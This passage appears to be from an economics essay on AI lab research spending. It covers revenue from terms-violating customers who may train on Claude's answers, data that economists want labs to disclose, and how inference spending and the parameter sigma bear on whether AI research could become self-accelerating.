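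Some of the answers a lab serves become training data for its competitors. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and says these customers probably include labs that train on Claude's answers. On nine months' revenue of $33 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. At the first half's serving cost of about 15 cents per dollar of sales, these customers used perhaps $250 million to $350 million of compute. Anthropic's accounts would show this compute as serving, but for a rival training on the answers it would be development, and the rival's own compute bill might not include it. Only some of these customers were labs, so the labs' share would be smaller, but even $100 million would be large next to the development budget of a company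 like MiniMax.

### What economists want labs to disclose

Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, published a list of data that labs could measure and feasibly share. They treat research effort as a combination of human researchers, experiment compute and inference compute that runs AI researchers. As in Ho and Whitfill's formula, its growth is an average of the growth of the inputs, weighted by spending, so the calculation needs both the split for a given year and its trend. The main requests on spending and inputs are these:

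| Requested data | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|
| Spending on experiment compute, by research area and over time | Shares for a few labs, mostly for a single year |
| Spending on inference compute for research | Almost nothing |
| Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | Headcounts for whole companies |
| Total research and development spending, with an index of input prices | Scattered figures and no suitable price index |
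| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Uncertain outside estimates |

The price index would separate real growth from inflation. Ordinary indices don't suit AI research, because compute prices fall quickly while wages don't. An index could also have shown how much of Anthropic's third-quarter spending increase came from higher chip prices.

The request for inference spending figures matters most for whether AI research could become self-accelerating. By the paper's rough calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, raised research effort by at least 15 percent. One of the paper's methods estimates that increase in effort by multiplying inference's share of research spending by an exponent of about 0.15 to 0.3. To reach 15 percent by this method, a lab would have to spend at least half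 its research budget on running AI researchers.

Anthropic was far below that threshold in the spring of 2026. If its internal use cost about $120 million a month, that was roughly 7 percent of its research and development expenses, which implies a gain of 1 to 2 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues get up to 9 percent from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity boost, though they think the engineers very likely overestimated it. Both results are below the threshold, but they differ by a factor of at least four. A published figure for internal inference would show how much of the difference comes from the guess about spending.

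Better accounts still wouldn't reveal sigma directly. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Because the budgets would be random, the result wouldn't depend on whether managers normally spend money well or on how accountants classify chips. They concede that this would be expensive. Teams in the same lab also share ideas, so a team with few chips might benefit from another team's experiments.

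A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. This would test the kind of labour that matters most for a software-only explosion. But AI labour also runs on chips, so the lab would have to separate the compute for running AI researchers from the compute for their experiments. Otherwise, teams could shift compute between the two without anyone noticing.

Cheapest of all would be a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Unfortunately, a doubling is too small a change to say much about sigma. With the equal-weight formula and compute fixed, more researchers raise output as follows:

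| Sigma | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 4.3 times |

No manager could reliably tell a 33 percent gain from a 46 percent one. The survey could still help show whether staff or compute is the current bottleneck. If managers expected much more from doubling compute than from doubling staff, that would suggest a shortage of compute. Asking about a tenfold increase would distinguish the values of sigma much better, but few managers have seen their team grow tenfold while its compute stayed the same.
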